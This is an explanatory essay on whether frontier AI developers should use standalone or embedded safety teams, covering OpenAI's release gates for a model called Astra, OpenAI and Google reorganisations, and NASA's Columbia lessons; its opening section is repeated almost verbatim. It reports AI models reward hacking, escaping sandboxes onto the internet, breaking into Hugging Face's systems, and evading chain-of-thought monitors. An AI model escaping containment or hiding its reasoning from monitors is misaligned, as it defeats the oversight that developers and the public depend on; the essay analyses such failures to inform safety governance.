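# Standalone safety teams and embedded safety responsibility in frontier AI companies

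## How a frontier AI developer decides whether a model is safe to release

Frontier developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model to the public, a developer has to judge whether it could do serious harm, either because a user misuses it or because the model takes actions that nobody authorised. Under California law and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, developers are now expected to document how they make this judgement, but they still make it themselves.

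People who work on AI safety disagree about who inside a company should judge whether a model is safe to release. The company can set up a separate team to do this, make the people who build the model responsible for its safety, or do both and add auditors. This long-standing disagreement became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Google both reorganised their safety staff.

Most of the work of deciding whether a model is safe to release happens well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the company trains and tests the model in closed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when the company releases it to outsiders. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Each of these transitions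 is a safety gate, meaning a point where training, internal use or release may not continue until the developer has met stated safety conditions.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published dated accounts of most of the steps. These are, however, the company's accounts of its own conduct.

### Training

A model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Much of the safety work at this stage involves cleaning up the tasks and tuning the graders so that cheating doesn't score well. Staff also confine the model to a sandbox, an environment that limits what it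 can reach. They run monitors over its actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working towards an answer.

A finding is any result of safety testing, monitoring or investigation that bears on whether to proceed, such as an alarm during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company handles these alarms. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar case occurred in September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*,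 the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days.

A developer that reviews a model's safety partway through training also needs a way to quickly carry out a decision to stop. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a "control room" from which OpenAI can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

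On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of test results and on experts' assessments. Astra had not attacked anyone, but in July other OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. For a few weeks, OpenAI therefore had two separate reasons to hold back, because of what other models had done and what Astra might be able to do.

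### Internal use

The next stage, internal use, is riskier than it sounds because employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, none of which it could reach from the sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Astra had to pass these before employees could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff.

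Internal use also reveals problems that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model, which the company had trained to work alone for long periods. During limited use by employees, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that evaluates whole sequences of actions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. I think the account also implies that a safety team that first examined this model in the weeks before public release would have started too late, because the problems appeared during internal use.

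## How a frontier AI developer decides whether a model is safe to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before a developer releases a new model to the public, someone has to judge whether the model could do serious harm, either because a user misuses it or because it takes actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, classes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage as a severe harm. The rules call for developers to document how they judge such risks, but developers still make the judgments themselves.

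People who work on AI safety disagree about who inside a company should do safety work. A company can set up a separate safety team, make the people who build the model responsible for its safety, or do both and add auditors. The disagreement became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Google both reorganised their safety staff.

Much of the work happens well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the company trains and tests the model in isolated computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A safety gate is a point like this, where training, internal use or release cannot continue until the developer has met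 stated safety conditions.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published dated accounts of most of the steps. Readers have reason to be cautious about these accounts, since the company is describing its own conduct.

### Training

A model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, so part of the safety work at this stage is cleaning up the tasks and tuning the graders until cheating no longer scores well. Staff also confine the model to a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, and monitor its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out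 before answering.

A finding is any result of safety testing, monitoring or investigation that bears on whether to proceed, such as an alarm during training. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system pages the safety, security and research teams when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In September 2026, a model found a way onto the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for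 11 days.

A decision to stop training partway through is not much use unless someone can carry it out quickly. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a "control room" from which OpenAI can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, based on a few days of test results and experts' assessments. Astra had not attacked anyone, but in July other OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After that incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra until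 28 August. The slowdown was a response to both the other models' behavior and Astra's possible hacking ability.

### Internal use

Internal use, the next stage, is riskier than its name suggests because employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, much of which the sandbox had kept out of reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Astra had to pass them before OpenAI allowed wider internal use. OpenAI also restricted the model's use for an initial period before making it broadly available to its own staff as a coding agent.

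Internal use can reveal problems that testing missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that evaluates whole sequences of actions rather than single actions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A safety team that became involved only in the weeks before public release would have been too late to respond to these failures during internal use.

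### Release

Before release, staff have to find out the most dangerous things the model could do, and then whether its safeguards hold. They judge the danger against thresholds the company set beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the model had seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set of tests from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser, it assembled an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine. On 1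 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by trying to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, and began the release two days later.

With a figure like 91.5%, someone still has to decide whether the remaining 8.5% is tolerable, given the other layers of protection. The least favorable result in Astra's system card required the same kind of decision. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and in some tests it evaded the monitors that read it. OpenAI disclosed this, noted that the evidence came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring, and released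 the model. That may well have been right, but someone else might have held the model back because of the same result, which is why so much of the dispute concerns who decides and whom they work for.

A developer can also delay a model or adjust it. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions) had declined, and it adjusted what the model refuses, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

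Staff continue to monitor the model after launch and correct what they have said about it. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Astra's classification therefore mattered for training as well as launch. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them included conditions for halting development and deployment.

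A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. The company publishes it after deciding to release the model, so outsiders can use it to examine the decision but not to change it beforehand.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. The developer is responsible for making the argument. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it should be able to explain why its systems "are safe enough" to develop or deploy.

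How far AI companies do this in practice is less clear. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

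### Four features that tell the arrangements apart

It helps to ask who does the safety work at any company, whom those people report to, who decides whether to release a model, and who is told.

AI companies often divide safety work among several teams. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work on making models reliable and aligned, and platform safety teams that write and enforce usage policies. A company could embed its alignment researchers in the teams that build models and still keep the team that measures dangerous capabilities separate.

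A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's priorities, budget, pay and promotion. It has little to do with where people sit in the office. Two people who run identical tests on the same model work under different conditions if one of them has a manager who must also deliver the launch on time.

A veto is the power to stop a step so that the people who want it cannot reverse the decision on their own authority. An override occurs when someone senior decides to proceed despite a safety objection. Those informed may include the chief executive, the board, other employees, regulators, the public and outside assessors, which are independent organisations with access to test a developer's models or practices.

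| | Standalone safety team | Embedded safety responsibility | Layered oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the safety work | A unit whose main job is to assess risk | The teams that build and ship the model | The builders, a separate function that challenges them, and auditors who check both |
| Whom they report to | Managers who do not answer for shipping the model | Managers who do | Builders to the managers who ship; challengers to other managers; auditors to the board |
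| Who decides | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Who is told | Not fixed | Not fixed | The board, through the auditors; others not fixed |

None of the three definitions specifies who decides whether to release a model, though people often argue as if they did. A separate safety team may have no veto. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes such a team at OpenAI at the time. The Preparedness Team, which studied the dangers, reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend measures. The company's leadership then chose what to do, subject to a veto by the board.

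Staff close to the builders may have real power to stop work. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the research team is among those who must pause a run. In August 2026 Amelia Glaese, whose title of vice-president of research and safety covers both jobs, said that people could not proceed with workloads that did not yet meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Whether this is strictly a veto depends on who may restart the run and whether that person also wants the model finished.

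The people who understand a model and the people who decide whether to release it can also be different. Four outside assessors began work inside OpenAI in November 2026, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ("Embedded" here means only that outsiders work on the premises, not that builders are responsible for safety.) An assessor can learn a lot about a model without having a vote on its release. A board can have the opposite problem. Caputo pointed out that OpenAI's board could overrule the leadership but relied for its information on groups whose members the chief executive appointed.

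### What the dispute turns on

Much of the argument is about whether a safety team's objection stops a release that the chief executive wants and, if it does, who can restart the release.

Safety measures take computing power and time from other projects, so developers have an incentive to skimp on them even when nobody orders it. OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Advocates of separate safety teams doubt that people with a deadline will volunteer for such burdens. Advocates of embedded responsibility reply that only the people building a model can plan for safety measures early, and that they will resent or evade demands that come late from outside.

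Another factor is who sees an unwelcome result. It may reach the board before the release decision, reach the public afterwards in a system card, or stay with the team that found it. A separate safety team could report directly to the board yet be the last to learn of problems, because the people building the model see them first.

A release gate has to keep working over repeated launches, but developers write the rules for their own gates and can rewrite them. At OpenAI, executive leadership and the heads of the safety units may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. A board committee oversees material changes, and the company publishes them within 30 days. A chief executive can quickly dissolve a separate safety team. Responsibility shared among many of the people building the models is harder to abolish, though it can become so diffuse that no one in particular is responsible.

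## How AI companies have reorganised their safety teams

Since 2024 OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on safety or on preparing for more capable AI. It denies a press report that it closed a fourth in July 2026. In August, Google told staff that it would move about 90 people, including those who test whether its models could help with weapons, out of the laboratory that builds the models. People on both sides of the argument about safety teams cite these events, often imprecisely. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaked memos and brief company statements, and on one important point a newspaper and a spokesperson give conflicting accounts.

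### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI set up two safety teams in 2023. In July it announced Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In October it announced Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. This team dealt with more immediate dangers, measuring whether OpenAI's most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act on their own in harmful ways.

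OpenAI’s Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike, a close colleague, followed him within hours. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The team grew out of earlier policy research at the company, so it's hard to say when it began. It ended in October 2024, when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blogger's history of the company, Brundage wrote that his research would have more impact outside OpenAI.

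OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments.

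*OpenAI 2024-2025* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which seems to overstate its role. Platformer described a small group that promoted the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone, while Ropek quoted a more technical-sounding company description, about keeping AI systems safe and aligned with human values. Mission Alignment had seven people, whereas Superalignment was a major research programme that had been promised a share of the company's computing power. The two closures shouldn't carry equal weight in a list of lost safety teams.

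OpenAI's Preparedness team outlasted the others, but its leadership changed repeatedly. Its head, Madry, moved to research on AI reasoning in mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by spring 2025 to become, by his own account, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safety measures to leadership. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness.

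| Team | Began | Ended | Where the people or the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Other research groups |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Disputed | Separate leads for separate risks, all under the head of safety |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Other teams; its leader became chief futurist |

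### The July 2026 merger

On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises the memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change. All the safety teams would report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen said the company made the change because models were training and shipping faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

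Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's Substack commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The reporting line for safety staff therefore runs from Jain to Glaese to Chen, who also leads the research that produces the models. This embeds safety responsibility at the level of senior management, even if the people running the tests still work in separate teams.

It's less clear how much of a break this was. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Stan also lists Heidecke's responsibilities, which included both work that shapes how a model behaves (model alignment and rule-based rewards) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The old arrangement was therefore probably not a fully independent safety team.

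Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. He left after the reorganisation. He may have been protesting against it, but he could equally have left because his job had just shrunk.

Several others left at around the same time, so OpenAI introduced the new structure while losing many of the people who knew how the old one worked. Achiam resigned four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. Sandhini Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She had led safety teams and was chairing the Safety Advisory Group when Obsolete wrote about it. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

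### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

When Heidecke's departure became public, OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Five weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Many journalists repeated the claim on 17 August, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

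The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Scandinaro was staying at the company. The Italian news agency Adnkronos, in its account of the report (*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*), adds that he would now focus on AI systems that can improve themselves.

The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on the Financial Times report. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) carries the same statement. The Next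 Web put the denial at the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It left the rest of the article unchanged and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that the work of assessing catastrophic risks continues and that different senior people are responsible for different kinds of risk. Only OpenAI says that these people report to Jain, but nothing in the Financial Times account conflicts with this.

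They dispute whether the people doing this work still form one team. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this, because OpenAI named no head of Preparedness and gave no number of staff. Both accounts could be true in a sense, if OpenAI kept the name for people who now work in different teams. The self-improvement role on OpenAI's list also resembles the new job that Adnkronos described for Scandinaro. If they are the same job, Scandinaro used to lead work on all the catastrophic risks and now leads work on one of them. This is an inference, but it fits everything both sides have said.

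Constantin's main worry was that no single team now looks at all of a model's risks together. A model that is good at both hacking and hiding its reasoning from monitors is more dangerous than either test result suggests, so someone has to consider the results together. According to OpenAI, all the leads report to Jain, which puts her in a position to do this, and the Safety Advisory Group may do some of it too. But Jain also has to run the rest of the safety organisation, whereas a head of Preparedness could make assessing the combined risks their main job.

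The July merger matters more for Preparedness's independence than the August dispute does. Even if OpenAI is right and Preparedness is intact, it isn't a standalone safety team, because it reports to Jain, who reports to Glaese, who reports to the executive in charge of building the models.

The dispute also affects the count of safety teams that OpenAI has closed. Adnkronos called Preparedness the third to disappear in two years, although the earlier closures it listed would make Preparedness the fourth. A careful count is three closures, with Preparedness as a disputed fourth.

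### OpenAI after August

Madry, the first head of Preparedness, announced on 19 October that he was returning to OpenAI, five months after leaving. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that AI progress had entered a "different regime" since his departure. He will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy.

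Madry hadn't led Preparedness since mid-2024, and when he left in May 2026 he wanted to work on how AI could transform the economy. Headlines that described his return as that of OpenAI's former safety chief were therefore true but a little misleading. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), neither Madry nor Pachocki gave Madry's formal title. His return puts an experienced evaluator of catastrophic risks close to the top of the company, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has rebuilt the team he used to lead or that he can delay a release.

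Other safety staff were still leaving. Infobae also reported that David Robinson, who had led the drafting of the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October and published an essay about what he considered a broken culture. Separately, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told The Wall Street Journal, for its article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and were not punished for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

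OpenAI has also been merging teams that don't work on safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company folded its robotics staff into larger research and product groups. Robotics research moved under Chen, as safety had. OpenAI said its general-purpose models could now handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. Altman had been urging employees to drop "side quests" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

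This gives some support to the idea that the safety merger was part of a general preference for fewer, larger teams under the people who run the main models, which would make hostility to safety a less likely motive. The consequences would be no better, though, because the company can lose a check on its other work when a safety team loses its independence, which isn't true of a robotics team.

### Was the merger to blame for the Hugging Face attack?

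OpenAI merged safety into research, its models later attacked Hugging Face, and it then reportedly disbanded the team that studies catastrophic risk. This sequence makes the new structure look bad, but it does not by itself show that the structure was to blame for the attack.

The dates don't support the idea that reorganising the safety teams caused the attack. News of the merger broke on 10 July, and the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. Training a model of that size takes more than a few days, and much of the infrastructure that failed to contain it presumably also predated the merger. The reported change to Preparedness came more than two weeks after the attack, so it can't have been a cause.

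If the attack is evidence against any arrangement, it is evidence against the earlier one, when Heidecke was in charge of safety systems and Preparedness undisputedly existed. Even this inference is weak, because it depends on who designed the test, who agreed to reduce the safeguards and whether anyone objected, and an organisation chart shows none of these.

The reorganisation could still have done harm by distracting people. Axios, citing WIRED, reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. Staff who are unsure whom they report to may be slower to follow up a warning. But that would be an argument against reorganising during a dangerous period, and it would apply equally to a company moving its safety staff out of research.

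After July, with safety under Glaese, OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Supporters of the merger can cite these decisions as serious evidence against the fear that the merged organisation would never slow down. The evidence is limited, however, because OpenAI made the decisions after its models had broken into another company's systems and while its newest models were becoming much better at hacking. It would have been under heavy pressure to slow down no matter who ran safety. A better test would be how the merged organisation responds to a worrying result that nobody outside the company knows about.

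The departures are hard to interpret too. aidatumpoint counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, depending on who qualifies. ETV Bharat noted that over roughly the same period, the company also lost its chief operating officer and chief revenue officer, and the head of its applications business gave up her full-time post. Safety leaders may have left at an unusual rate, but showing this would require comparing their departures with everyone else's. They also gave different reasons for leaving. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, while Madry said he wanted to work on something else.

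### Google moves its testers to global affairs

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its AI Responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the reorganisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave the team's size as roughly 90 people and the date of the move as early September.

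The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, work similar to that of OpenAI's Preparedness team. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically, which is closer to social science.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter summary of Woo's report. Some asked to transfer to research groups instead. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, also described a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

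Google said it was bringing together teams that work on safety and responsibility to give them more influence over its models and products, according to a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* ("Google moves AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind"). Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the risk assessment team, said its work and staff numbers would not change and it would keep its access to DeepMind and to computing infrastructure. She also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important.

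These promises are fairly specific, and outsiders could check at least one of them by watching what the team publishes. They would find it harder to check the testers' access, which is also easier to lose. A tester inside the laboratory hears about a new model in casual conversation, while a tester in another division may not know to ask about it. King can guarantee that her staff will keep their accounts and permissions, but not that engineers will think to mention things to them.

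Google had moved people the other way two years earlier. In *Building for our AI future*, from April 2024, it announced that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It also described moving other responsibility teams into a central trust and safety group. The staff who moved in 2024 may not be the same staff who moved in 2026. But if being close to the builders justified a reorganisation in 2024, Google should explain to its employees why they can now work without it.

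On 5 August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief executive was becoming its chairman and that the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company. The transfer of the responsibility team may have had as much to do with this change in management as with any theory about safety.

By the definition of a standalone safety team, Google's testers arguably became more independent, because their new division doesn't build or ship Gemini, whereas DeepMind does. Yet the staff complained that they were losing independence, and I find their complaint easy to understand. Even without a product to launch, a division that lobbies governments and manages public policy has reasons to dislike an alarming finding, especially one that a regulator might ask to see.

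### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, spreads its safety work over several groups. In 2025 these included researchers who study alignment and the internal workings of models, a safeguards team that deals with misuse, and a "frontier red team" that looks for dangerous capabilities. The red team sat in the policy division, so Anthropic put people who test for catastrophic risks alongside people who talk to governments before Google did.

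Anthropic also has a responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety framework. Under the 2024 version of that framework, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Anthropic thus had specialised safety teams but gave one of the most important safety jobs to someone with a large part in building the models, which is closer to a mixed arrangement than to a standalone one. The details may have changed since.

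In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The transfer was larger than Google's, but it was a different kind of change. It added people to fix problems and didn't obviously change who decides whether a model is safe to release. Some of the work, such as keeping the service running, has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Microsoft and Meta both broke up teams in 2023, before most of the events at OpenAI. In March, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. An earlier reorganisation had already cut the team from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules centrally. In November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and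 others to AI infrastructure.

Meta more or less dissolved its central team and left safety to the product groups, while Microsoft kept its central office and cut the people who worked most closely with its product designers. Microsoft's case shows that companies in a hurry do not always dissolve the central team. Neither the Meta team nor the Microsoft team that was cut had the job of assessing catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the two cases are only loosely comparable with Superalignment or Preparedness.

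## The case for a standalone safety team

People who have spent a year building a model usually want to see it released, which makes them poor judges of whether it should be. A standalone safety team doesn't have a launch to defend. Even honest builders may attribute a test result that alarms an outsider to a flaw in the test, and they often know enough to argue the point well.

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment and Superalignment teams for three years before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he argues that a decision with some risk of disaster should at minimum involve people who have no conflict of interest. He doesn't trust people with vast amounts of money or power at stake to make such a decision alone. He also doubts that people who have spent a lot of time building a system and making it safe can think critically about its dangers.

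That second group includes many safety researchers. Someone who spent months designing a model's safeguards has a stake in believing that they work, so Saunders' argument implies separating the people who assess safeguards from the people who design them, even if all of them work on safety. It also implies that a standalone team inside the company is only a partial solution, because its members may own shares and the chief executive can fire them. Saunders complained that the chief executive could override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and that the company could have dismissed a dissenting member and then used an exit agreement to keep that person quiet. (OpenAI has since taken steps to roll those agreements back.)

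Saunders gives an example of what safety-minded staff can achieve. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. By the time he wrote this account, many or perhaps all of those who had spoken up had left. The account comes from one participant, and he doesn't say which teams the others belonged to.

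A separate team can also look for risks that span several products. Constantin feared that nobody would have this job if OpenAI split up its Preparedness team.

Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. In a standalone team, they can check each other's work and compare successive models, whereas a lone specialist in a product group may have no colleague able to spot a mistake. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Departures on that scale show how quickly a company can lose safety expertise, and that having dedicated safety staff doesn't guarantee keeping them.

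A separate team also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible. A director or regulator can ask its head what the team found and whom it told. If every engineer is responsible for safety, it is harder to know whom to ask.

### NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident

The best-known evidence for independence comes from spaceflight. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

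NASA had plenty of safety staff, but most of them depended for funding on the shuttle programme, whose work they were supposed to check. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme with less money could buy fewer of them. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but gave its head no such authority, and safety staff continued to depend on other parts of NASA for funding. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost in 2003.

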